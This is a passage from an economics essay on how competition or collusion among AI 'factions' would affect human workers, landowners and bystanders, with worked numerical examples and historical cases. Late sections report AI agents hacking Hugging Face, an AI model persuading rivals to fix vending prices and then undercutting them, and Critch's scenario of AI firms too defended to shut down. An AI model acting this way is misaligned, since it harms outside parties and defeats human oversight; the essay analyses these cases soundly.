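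After that finding drew publicity, the attorney general of Washington State persuaded 239 chains to give up their clauses nationwide between July 2018 and February 2020. Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings*, compared the change in pay at each chain after it signed with the change at employers that had not signed, across many industries, including tax preparation and car rental. By the end of the period, pay in job advertisements had risen by about 6 percent and pay reported by workers had risen by about 4 percent. The rise in reported pay averaged only 2.3 percent over the whole time after signing. Chains did not have to tell workers that the clauses were gone, which may have slowed the gains.

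Lafontaine, Saattvic and Slade (2024), in *No–Poaching Clauses in Franchise Contracts*, studied only restaurant chains and estimated the wage gain at about 5 percent. Their result depends on which job advertisements they count. In 2018 job sites began filling in missing wages with their own estimates, which may well not account for whether a chain ever had a no-poaching clause. The estimated gain by 2019 was 4.8 percent excluding those advertisements, but 1.9 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after including them and correcting for the many advertisements that state no wage.

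Lafontaine and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Levy and others that found no effect on quick-service restaurant wages in Rhode Island and southwest Florida. The two larger studies differ on who gained most. Callaci and colleagues found bigger increases for salaried staff than for hourly workers, while Lafontaine and colleagues could not distinguish managers from everyone else.

If the no-poach clauses did hold down pay, a shortage of restaurants can't be the reason. In one lawsuit against McDonald's, the judge concluded that the company lacked market power because there were 517 quick-service restaurants within ten miles of the worker's home. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2023. Lafontaine and colleagues attribute the effect to the difficulty of finding and changing jobs, which the clauses increased, and they found larger pay gains at chains that placed a larger share of the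 job advertisements. For someone who already knows how to run a McDonald's kitchen, the easiest way to get a better job may be to move to another McDonald's. A few AI factions that agreed not to compete for each other's workers could likewise lower pay even while many human employers were still hiring.

### Rival buyers in the fur trade

The North American fur trade is a much older example of what can happen when a second large buyer arrives. From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm with a royal charter, bought beaver pelts from Native hunters and traders at posts around Hudson Bay. European felt-makers turned the fur into hats. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the company's account books to build an index of how much Native traders received for their furs in European goods such as guns, kettles and cloth.

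At Fort Albany the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. In 1732 the French trader la Vérendrye entered the region and the index jumped to 81, which meant about 16 percent more goods for the same furs. At York Factory, another company post, the index had settled at about 70 by 1724 and jumped in 1738, the year la Vérendrye set up a post in York Factory's trading area.

Demand for hats was also raising the price of pelts in Europe, and Carlos and Lewis credit both causes. But the timing suggests that demand alone would not have raised the index at Fort Albany. The average pelt sold in London for about 5 shillings before 1723 and 9.56 shillings in 1729, yet the index stayed near 70. It rose in 1732, when a pelt sold for only 7.12 shillings in London but the company had a competitor. The company seems to have kept most of the earlier increase.

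Native traders played the English and French off against each other. A review of Carlos and Lewis's book in Commonplace notes that company posts closer to the French had some leeway to depart from the official price list. The company also kept its suppliers from leaving by paying them in credit at its own posts, so they had to buy where they sold, according to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*. It began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railroad was bringing rival traders much nearer. The strongest rivalry had ended long before, in 1821, when the company merged with its main competitor, the Northwest Company. It then ran the trade as a monopsony until the late 1840s.

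When higher prices brought Native hunters more goods for their pelts, they hunted more, and Native traders spent a growing share of their earnings on luxuries. Carlos and Lewis therefore reject the claim, made by many historians, that Native hunters had fixed wants and would trap less if each pelt earned more.

The beaver could not keep up. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 pelts a year from 1740 to 1743 and only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Nobody counted live beavers, so Carlos and Lewis simulated the population with a standard formula in which

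yearly growth = aX − bX²,

where X is the number of beavers and a and b are constants. Growth is fastest when the population is half of what the land could support, and hunters can then take the largest harvest that lasts. In the simulation the stock stayed near that size until the 1730s, then fell to about half of it. By the formula, a stock that small grows only three quarters as fast, so the land could sustain a quarter fewer pelts each year.

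Hunters could have agreed to take fewer animals, but their property rules gave them little reason to. The rules barred outsiders from trapping on another group's territory for trade, while letting them hunt there for food, including beaver. This protected families from starvation, and it also meant that a hunter who left a beaver alive might be leaving it for somebody else. Rival buyers raised hunters' incomes, but because nobody fully controlled the animals, part of the gain came from hunting that reduced later harvests.

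### AI factions as buyers

If factions bid for what people own, the fur trade suggests that suppliers would gain only where the factions' reach overlaps. Fur prices at York Factory jumped six years after those at Fort Albany, once the French had reached York Factory too. Two factions could be bitter rivals worldwide while each was the only buyer in its own region, without any agreement between them. Owners of energy sites would be especially exposed, since they cannot move a dam site to where bids are higher.

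Collusion among buyers also affects land differently from labor. The cartel in the wage example hires half as many people as competing buyers would, but the supply of windy land doesn't depend on its price. The factions build the turbines whether or not they collude, so, as with the town's grid connection, a buyer cartel moves money from the owner to the factions without wasting anything.

Water is more like the beaver case. If several landowners draw on one aquifer and rival AI factions bid up the price of cooling water, each owner has reason to pump before the neighbors do. A buyer cartel would pay the owners less, and they would probably leave more water in the ground.

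Data about people can be sold more than once. A woman who sells her medical records to one faction can sell the same records to another, so neither has to outbid the other. An exclusive sale would make them bid against each other, but only if her records were worth bidding for. When a million similar records are for sale, hers add little, and she is like Mohseni's interchangeable groups, whose price falls to their outside option however many factions are buying. Her brother also reveals some of her genetic data if he sells his own.

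AI agents already buy human labor on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened on February 1, 2026, lets them hire people for jobs that software can't do, such as making deliveries or taking photographs. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported in July that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count. It also reported that the agents usually work for a company or a developer, so these buyers are not yet factions with aims of their own.

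Work was scarce, at least in the first weeks. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, counted about 70 agents on the site and described a $40 errand to collect a package that drew 30 applicants and still went undone. A reporter for Ars Technica looked for work there for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). On its promotional page at Y Combinator, a startup investor, the company lists paid data collection and an AI-managed laundromat among its projects and predicts that AI will create more human work. None of these sources shows what the site's workers typically earn.

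Because sellers far outnumber buyers on such a site, people compete mainly with each other, and a second or third agent looking for a courier would hardly change the rate. The site itself could affect the rate more. If most factions hired through one platform that suggested a rate for every task, they could all end up paying a cartel's wage without ever dealing with each other.

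## Whether human labor and land keep their price

In the wage example, only people could do the work, so competing buyers paid each worker 70, the full value of the worker's output. If a machine does the same work for 12, no buyer will pay a person more than that, however valuable the output is. Attracting L workers still takes a wage of 10 + L, so competing buyers hire 2 people at 12 and use machines for the rest. Workers' surplus is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2.

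A buyer cartel would choose the number of workers that saves it the most compared with using machines:

(12 − 10 − L) × L.

Once the machine exists, a single buyer hires 1 person at a wage of 11, and workers' surplus is 0.5. Competition between buyers would raise that surplus by 1.5, compared with 1,350 before the machine existed.

| Cost of the machine | Wage, competing buyers | Wage, buyer cartel | Workers' surplus, competing buyers | Workers' surplus, buyer cartel | Workers' gain from competition |
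|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 70 | 40 | 1,800 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 450 | 112.5 | 337.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 or less | nobody hired | nobody hired | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals ⅜ × (cost of the machine − 10)², so it shrinks much faster than the wage does as machines get cheaper. In the row for 40, the cartel's wage drops from 40 to 25 even though the machine costs as much as the old wage. The machine still saves the cartel money, because its last worker cost it about 70, counting the raise it had to give everyone else.

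Rivalry can also hurt workers when factions sell machine work to others. In the medical-advice example, a human doctor whose advice was as good as the machines' could charge 60 an hour if the factions colluded but only 20 if they competed. Competition between the factions therefore benefits her patients at her expense. The factions would benefit if she retired, because she competes with them.

### What comparative advantage promises

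Economists often answer fears about automation with *comparative advantage*, an idea that David Ricardo formalized in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib gives the example of a master weaver in the 1800s who could do everything faster than his apprentice but still had the apprentice wind the bobbins, because every hour the master spent winding was an hour away from the loom.

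Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases his hope for well-paid human jobs on comparative advantage. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. Suppose she would produce only $50 as an engineer. She still has work, although the computer is better at both jobs, because the two produce $2,200 together if she sees the patient and the computer does the engineering, but only $1,050 if they swap.

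She does a fifth as much medical work as the computer, so nobody will pay her more than a fifth of what the computer costs to rent. While the rent is $2,000 an hour, that limit is $400, and she can earn the full $200 her work is worth. If computers become so plentiful that the rent falls to $50, she can earn at most $10. Her comparative advantage in medicine is as large as before, but if food and housing cost her $15 an hour, she cannot live on her pay.

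Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this objection in general form, arguing that comparative advantage shows both sides gain from trade but allows wages too low to buy food. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. When people did all the work, starvation set a floor under wages, because a shrinking workforce eventually pushed them back up. Once machines can do the same work, the floor becomes the cost of running a machine. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there are or who gets the gains.

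Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long-run wage when AI can do every kind of work given enough *compute* (computing power). In his model, compute grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, and a person's wage settles at the value of the compute needed to replace them. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. People are like a small country trading with a very large one. The large country may still make some of everything, and then its costs set the prices.

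Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. People could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they will not accept lower total wages outside it. The proof requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone have to outbid the AI economy for them.

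Even where wages don't fall, labor's share of income in this model falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Several billion brains would still perform only a tiny fraction of that total. Factions in such an economy would pay each worker a steady wage but lose almost no output if everyone quit. In Mohseni's terms, the fraction of output that an AI can produce without people would be close to one.

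Smaller amounts of AI could also raise pay while reducing labor's share of income. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this happens when AI substitutes for labor fairly well but not too well. A summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, *The economics of transformative AI*, describes a longer path where wages probably rise until automation passes some threshold, then suddenly collapse.

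### How many machine workers there could be

The doctor's wage depends on how scarce computers are, and optimists and their critics disagree about how scarce they will be. Smith expects compute always to be scarce enough that its owners save it for the most valuable uses, because more computers would make society richer and a richer society would find more for them to do. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that this outcome is possible but not certain, and that it requires some limit on AI that does not also apply to people.

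He thinks chip manufacturing may be such a limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be holding production back. An Econlib article adds a physical limit, concluding that density can improve only about 140-fold because gates on today's chips sit about 48 nanometers apart and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometers wide. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, and chips are surfaces, so shrinking parts in both directions would leave much more room for improvement.

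The critics reply that machine workers would share features of both labor and capital. They could found companies and invent products as new human workers do, so an economy with more of them would not run out of things to do. They should also get cheaper as factories make more of them, like other manufactured goods. A human workforce takes decades to double, and demand for an ordinary machine is eventually satisfied. Neither limit would apply to machine workers, so their number could grow until something else ran short.

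Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use the most advanced models, or billions if they use efficient open models. A few billion people work worldwide, but today's agents cannot do most of their jobs, so the estimate does not measure how many workers agents could replace.

Better software makes Smith's position harder to defend. Epoch AI's collection also reports that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests of math, science and games. If medical AI improved that much and the rent on computers stayed the same, the doctor would do one sixty-fifth as much work as the computer instead of one fifth, and the rent would have to reach $13,000 before she could earn $200 again. Smith may be right that a richer society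 bids up the price of compute, but the price would have to rise as fast as the software improves. Some of the measured fall probably comes from cheaper chips, and software cannot improve at this rate forever. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives three conditions under which abundant compute would leave less-skilled people without work. AI must be able to finish tasks without human involvement, there must be more compute than the tasks ready for it can use, and it must cost too much to turn people's vague needs into new tasks that an AI can attempt and someone can check.

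Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and an AI working alone solves 80 percent of the problems it gets, so giving it a task is worth 0.8. If preparing a task costs 0.3, entrepreneurs keep preparing tasks until compute is scarce again and earns 0.5 per task. Human work then saves compute, so wages stay positive, as Garicano found. They may still be too low to live on, as the doctor's $10 shows. If preparing a task costs 0.9, nobody prepares more. Spare compute becomes free, and the 0.8 goes to whoever controls the existing tasks.

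In Garicano's analysis, people do much better if every task needs a person somewhere, to take responsibility or do something physical. All the income would then go to labor, even with unlimited free compute, and pay gaps between more and less skilled workers would be smaller. For people who sell work to factions, this requirement might matter more than the number of factions.

### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom comparative advantage failed to save. They remained relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed. Feed had become cheaper, but Smith explains that horses used other resources that had become more valuable elsewhere, especially city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them.

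People also use up resources when they work. Suppose a human driver with a van completes deliveries worth 20 in an hour, while an AI driver completes deliveries worth 40. If vans rent for 15 an hour, the human's work is worth 5 an hour. If AI drivers bid the rent up to 25, an employer would lose 5 an hour even if she worked for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's 2024 essay, argues that most jobs involve valuable inputs in this way. It adds that explaining a job to a person might take longer than having an AI do it.

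Epoch AI's wage article traces the same squeeze through the whole economy with the formula

output = A × laborᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ,

where A stands for technology and the exponents add up to 1. Let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1, and let machine workers and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output grows about 500-fold. Each worker, human or machine, now produces and earns half as much as before. Better technology could make up the difference by doubling A, so with a small exponent on land the squeeze is slow. Epoch AI's author thinks that innovation might keep wages up for many years, but that physical limits will eventually slow it. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are one person's guess, informed by the argument rather than calculated from it.

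One commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* says it would make sense to use the inputs that keep people alive to produce more AI labor. The reply calls perfect substitution "a very big if", because beating people at a narrowly defined job does not make AI a perfect substitute for them.

People also differ from horses in that they vote and own property. Smith expects governments to limit or tax AI before it prices people out of energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that this argument is political and no longer economic. That seems right, and it means that people would depend on a government strong enough to restrain the factions.

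### What labor markets show so far

Garicano cites payroll data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published in August 2025, in which employment fell among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. But within firms that gave customer-support staff an AI assistant, the least experienced staff gained the most.

In radiology, by contrast, demand for workers has risen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model beat radiologists on some tests. Garicano reports that demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs, and attributes this to liability and the variety of real cases, which keep a person involved in every scan. All this evidence concerns systems that people own and supervise, so we can infer little from it about wages once AI can work alone, and even less about factions that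 hire for their own purposes.

### Land under rival bidders

Factions can't manufacture more land the way they can manufacture more labor. They might get by with less land by building upward or generating more power per acre, but if they keep expanding, they will probably need land long after they stop needing workers. It is less clear which people would gain from this.

Suppose a region has 100 plots, all farmed. The food from the most valuable plot is worth almost 110 and the food from the last is worth 10, so if F plots remain in farming, farmers can pay a rent of

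110 − F.

When all 100 plots are farmed, the rent is 10 per plot. Suppose two factions arrive that can each gain 50 from any plot by using it for computers or solar panels. To outbid the farmers for T plots, they must pay a rent of 10 + T per plot, the same formula as for workers. If the factions compete, the rent rises to 50 and they take 40 plots. If they form a buyer cartel, they take 20 plots at a rent of 30, because taking more would raise the rent on all of them.

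| | Before the factions | Rival bidders | Buyer cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots farmed | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Rent per plot | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Landowners' income | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Food buyers' surplus | 5,000 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| People's total | 6,000 | 6,800 | 6,200 |

People as a whole do best when the factions compete. But if 100 people eat equal shares of the food and ten of them own all the land, each owner gains 368 from the arrival of competing factions and each of the other ninety loses 32. Under the cartel, people without land lose only 18 each. Collusion between the factions is therefore better than competition for tenants and for anyone who buys food or electricity without owning land or power plants. Nobody lost out in this way over the windy ridge in the last section because the ridge had no other use.

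Restrepo likewise argues that even if AI could not expand the supply of land, wages and the returns to land and other scarce resources would together still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is reassuring only for people who own some of that land or those resources. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence but still expect most people to be much better off, because people also earn income from investments. Their company works on automating labor, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. People with no investments would need others, or a government, to share with them.

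The owners' gain also lasts only as long as others respect their titles. An owner who sells a plot outright to the faction receives the value of its future rents in one payment, and the faction collects the rents from then on. If most owners sold and spent the money, their children would be in the same position as the ninety.

Rents may not rise everywhere. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people divide their money between goods that AI makes cheaply, a fixed resource such as land, and everything else. Land rents rise only if people spend less overall on the AI-made goods, which leaves more money to compete for land. If people spend more on those goods as they get cheaper, rents fall. The paper is unreviewed, AI tools did much of the derivation and drafting, and according to its AI-use statement, the proofs still need a final manual check. The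 model also leaves out data centers' own demand for land, which drives up the rent in the example.

Markets have moved essential resources away from local people before. Smith notes that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. He also notes that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He now favors laws to stop data centers from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

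In the example, a law that let the factions use only 20 plots would protect food buyers as well as the cartel did. The farmers would again set the rent at 30, and a permit to use a plot would be worth 20 to a faction. If the government auctioned the permits and the factions bid against each other, the government would collect 400, the amount the cartel would have kept as profit. Sharing this equally among all 100 people would cut the loss of each person without land from 18 to 14. People would be 200 worse off in total than under unrestricted competition, but landowners would lose more than 200 and the others would gain as a group.

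## Humans as bystanders

A faction can harm people it never trades with, as when smoke from its power station reaches the neighbors. Medema (2020) writes that in the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought such harm was common but hesitated to recommend state action, fearing that it might do more damage than the original problem. In the early twentieth century A. C. Pigou made such harm an established part of economic theory. The usual remedy, a tax on each unit equal to the harm it does, is called a Pigouvian tax.

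Such harm can reverse the usual judgment against cartels, because a cartel that sells less also pollutes less. If the medical-advice sellers colluded to sell less, for example, they would also pollute the river less. The economist James Buchanan first pointed out this effect of cartels in 1969, as Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues note in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (2024).

### Fifty of harm for every hour sold

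Suppose each hour of medical advice in the earlier example also causes 50 of harm to people living near the sellers' power stations. Competing sellers supply 80 hours and cause 4,000 of harm, while the cartel supplies 40 hours and causes 2,000. A neighbor who never buys advice prefers the cartel, and a patient who lives far from any power station prefers competition.

Many people would be both. Take a group who buy all the advice and suffer all the harm, and let h be the harm per hour. They end up with

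competition: 3,200 − 80h
cartel: 800 − 40h.

The cartel reduces humans' surplus by 2,400 and the harm to them by 40h, so they prefer it only if h exceeds 60. When h is 50, they are still better off under competition, with a net surplus of −800 compared with −1,200 under the cartel.

Both of those figures are negative, so this group would be better off if nobody sold the advice. Competition is worse for them than a ban whenever the harm exceeds 40 an hour. Anyone in the group who prefers the cartel to competition would therefore like a ban even more, and the cartel is their best option only where nobody can limit the sellers in another way.

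Economists who add up everyone's gains would also count the cartel's profit of 1,600, which makes the cartel better than competition once the harm exceeds 20 an hour. For people, the threshold is 20 if human shareholders own the sellers and receive the profit, and 60 if the sellers are factions that spend it on their own goals.

A government that could tax the sellers would do better than either market. With a tax of 50 an hour, competing sellers charge 70 and sell 30 hours, and the revenue is enough to compensate every neighbor. The table also shows the results of the same tax on the cartel.

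| | Competition | Cartel | Competition, taxed | Cartel, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours sold | 80 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 | 450 | 112.5 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Harm to bystanders | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| People's total | −800 | −1,200 | 450 | 112.5 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 225 |
| Total with profit | −800 | 400 | 450 | 337.5 |

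Buchanan warned against taxing a monopolist in this way. The cartel already sells close to the best total of 30 hours, and the tax cuts its sales to 15, so the total including profit falls from 400 to 337.5. But if the profit goes to factions, people have little reason to share his concern, because the tax raises people's own total from −1,200 to 112.5. The tax requires a government that can make the factions pay.

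### What the oil cartel did to emissions

Burning oil harms people who never bought any, and OPEC, a cartel of oil-exporting countries, has held back output for decades. Asker and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide this kept out of the air by using the costs and output of oil fields worldwide to simulate a competitive market between 1970 and 2021, in which the cheapest fields produce first. Emissions in the simulation were 67.7 billion tons higher than in reality, which is nearly two years of current global emissions.

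The cartel also slightly raised average emissions per barrel. Its members own most of the cheap oil, which tends to take less energy to extract and refine, and when they held it back, other producers pumped more of the dirtier kind. Asker and colleagues estimate that burning less oil brought a benefit of $5,586 billion and that the switch to dirtier oil did $1,512 billion of damage, for a net benefit of about $4,073 billion. The benefit was larger than the damage because over 80 percent of the emissions come from using the fuel, whichever field it came from.

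The estimate comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its simulated market lacks the real market's taxes, subsidies and other distortions, so OPEC did not cause the whole difference between the two. Oil left in the ground this year can be burned later, and in the long run the cartel mostly changes when oil is burned. The paper also leaves out what drivers and other oil users lost by paying more, so it can't show whether people who both bought the oil and live with the warming came out ahead.

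*Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?*, a study of the electricity market in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, found that firms able to influence the price cut their emissions by about 20 percent relative to other firms. Changes in costs explain around two thirds of the reductions, which leaves a smaller role for market power.

If two AI factions colluded, a third with dirtier power stations might expand to serve the customers they turned away. Competition could also make AI cleaner. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In the model, competition makes revenue grow more slowly with capability, so the developers pay more attention to energy costs, and extra renewable power does more to move them off carbon. For some levels of market investment, at least one of them runs entirely on renewables.

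The cartel in the medical-advice example protects the neighbors only because it charges every patient the same price. If the sellers knew the most each patient would pay and charged exactly that, they would sell all 80 hours even as a cartel, because every hour would bring in more than it cost. The neighbors would suffer the full 4,000 of harm, and the patients would get no surplus to offset it.

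Collusion among buyers may not help bystanders either. Factions that rig the bidding for the town's grid connection still use the connection, so the neighbors breathe the same fumes.

### Harm from the rivalry itself

Factions may also spend resources on beating each other, through weapons, sabotage or sheer speed. Suppose two factions compete for a prize worth 100, perhaps control of a port, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. A faction that spends x against a rival that spends y expects

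100 × x / (x + y) − x.

Each of the two factions ends up spending 25, because spending 24 or 26 against a rival's 25 would leave it slightly worse off. Each wins half the time, as it would if both spent nothing, so their combined spending of 50 gives neither an advantage. Four factions would spend 75 in total. Every unit spent may harm people near the port, through damaged power lines or stray weapons.

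Here an agreement helps bystanders more directly than a price cartel does, and it doesn't have to raise any price. If the factions drew lots for the port, each could expect 50 instead of 25, so they have a reason to stop fighting even if they don't care about anyone nearby, as gangs do when they call a truce.

Competition on speed is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one, and that many of the possible harms fall on third parties, which weakens its incentive to test. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed quite severe harms to developers rushing and cutting corners. Another proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum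 safety standards. This would be an agreement among competitors to limit how they compete, partly for the public's benefit.

AI factions might not have the same reason as human developers to agree to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the usual externality, where a third party bears all the harm, from a race to build AGI in which the danger falls on all the racers alike. Human developers would die in a pandemic that their own systems helped to start, but the systems might keep running. Factions would agree to slow down if speed were expensive for them or if accidents damaged their equipment, but they would gain nothing from an agreement if hurrying endangered only people.

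Cooperation among AIs can also harm bystanders. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were working together rather than competing spent several days in July 2026 hacking Hugging Face, an outside company. The attack did not arise from any deal.

### Using up what people need

Suppose two factions cool their computers with water from a lake that a town drinks from. Each pumps too fast because the other can take whatever water it leaves, the same problem faced by the beaver hunters and the landowners who shared an aquifer. If the factions acted together and expected to need the lake for years, they would pump more slowly.

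But the factions would be protecting the lake for their own use. Water that would poison a person can still cool computers, so the factions might keep the lake full but let it become undrinkable. They would have no reason to protect topsoil if they never used it. Collusion conserves a resource for people only to the extent that the factions want the same resource as people do, in the same condition and for about as long.

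Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about a single dominant AI, suggesting that it would keep pollution to a sustainable level if it were patient enough. But in the model behind this claim, the AI depends partly on what humans produce, so it gets less when people are sick or hungry. By the walk-away test those people are suppliers, even if nobody pays them. The argument doesn't apply to people whose work the AI doesn't need.

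### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how ordinary competition could turn people from customers and workers into bystanders. Technology companies sell rival software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Robots replace their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

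These firms become a "production web" that can run with no outside input and sells people abundant goods very cheaply. By the time people understand that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

For most of the story, customers do very well because the firms sell so much for so little. Critch points out that this makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against the firms, since antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, which judges firms by their effects on consumers. A court applying this standard to the medical-advice market would count the 3,200 of buyers' surplus but not the 4,000 of harm.

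In another version, governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch concludes that the outcome doesn't depend much on who automates first, because the pressure to produce pushes everyone the same way. He suggests reducing that pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for the firms to deal with one another.

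A cartel would fit that advice at first. While the firms sell mainly to people, collusion would raise prices, reduce output and slow the damage. Later it would do much less, because a cartel restricts output to get a higher price from outsiders, and firms that produce for one another have few outsiders to overcharge. If all the firms merged, the combined firm would have no reason to build fewer machines for its own use. It might build more, because its parts would stop charging each other a markup.

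The story also leaves unclear why nobody spends some of the profits on clean water if people still own shares in these firms and each firm's AI works faithfully for its shareholders. Boards may stop reviewing their AI's decisions because reviews slow the firm down, even though every board would prefer that all of them kept reviewing. In that case, human owners need to reach an agreement while they are still in charge. If the AIs never shared the shareholders' goals, such an agreement would come too late to help, and the story would depend as much on the AIs' goals as on competition.

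### Paying a faction to stop

People who can't regulate a faction might still be able to pay it to stop harming them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and their victims can bargain. If a factory's smoke costs the neighbors more than stopping it would cost the factory, some payment would leave both better off. Thompson applies this to an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. Humanity may be able to pay it to hold back, if defining and enforcing the terms doesn't cost too much. Thompson adds that people have a stronger incentive to find a way to pay when the harm is larger.

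If the medical-advice cartel cut its sales from 40 hours to 30, its profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,500, and its neighbors would suffer 500 less harm. Both would gain if the neighbors paid the cartel between 100 and 500 to make the cut.

The cartel and its neighbors need to agree on what happens without a deal. If the law gives the neighbors a right to clean air, the cartel has to pay them for permission to pollute. If the law lets the cartel pollute, the neighbors have to pay it to pollute less. Coase's argument works in either case, although the neighbors are much poorer in the second. If nobody recognizes any rights, the cartel could announce an extra power station just to be paid not to build it.

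It is harder to meet the condition of having something to pay with, because a bystander usually has nothing the faction wants. Suppose a faction gains 1,000 by draining a lake, and everything the townspeople own is worth 200 to it. They might value the lake at far more than 1,000, since they will die without it, but they can offer at most 200. Thompson is right that greater harm makes people more eager to pay, but it doesn't increase what they can offer. If they own something worth 1,000 to the faction, such as land or a permit, they are potential suppliers and in a much better position, provided the faction prefers buying it to taking it.

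Someone also has to make the faction keep its word. Where no court can, the townspeople could pay monthly and stop if the water turned foul. That might work for water, which they can test, but it would work less well for a harm that appears twenty years later or that they can't trace to a particular faction.

Competition makes it harder for neighbors to enforce a deal that pays a seller to reduce its smoke. A competing seller of medical advice earns no profit, so it would stop for a very small payment, but its patients would go to another seller and the smoke would continue. The neighbors would have to pay every seller and anyone who might become one. A cartel can promise a real reduction because it controls all the sales. Collusion also helps bystanders here before anyone pays, since a cartel sells less than competing firms would and so produces less smoke.

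Coase put great weight on the cost of making deals. Ruffin's *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy* recounts that Coase explained the existence of firms by the cost of negotiating, writing and enforcing contracts. If pollution does 2,000 of harm, spread equally over 1,000 neighbors, each loses 2, and none will spend an afternoon worth 10 negotiating. Each would also rather let the others pay, because clean air reaches those who paid nothing. AI assistants that negotiated for people could make the talks much cheaper, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to let others pay.

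The deal can also do more harm than good if only some of the people it affects take part. The neighbors and the cartel would together gain most by agreeing to cut sales to 15 hours, which costs the cartel 625 and spares the neighbors 1,250. Even if the neighbors pay the cartel only the minimum of 625, they gain 625, which is less than the 687.5 of surplus the patients lose. The neighbors would sign anyway unless the patients found the money to outbid them.

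## What holds a cartel together, and how AI agents behave in market experiments

The medical-advice and wage examples assumed that cartel members could keep one another from cheating. If real factions can't do that, customers and workers benefit from rivalry even when every faction would prefer to collude. Bystanders, however, lose any protection they would have had from a cartel selling less.

### Why members cheat and what stops them

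Suppose two factions run the medical-advice cartel. Each charges 60, sells 20 hours and earns 800. If one of them drops its price to 59, every buyer switches to it. It sells 41 hours at a margin of 39 and earns 1,599, almost twice as much, while the other earns nothing. In a cartel of five, each member earns 320 and could earn about five times as much by undercutting the others.

According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, three AI models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run vending machines. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

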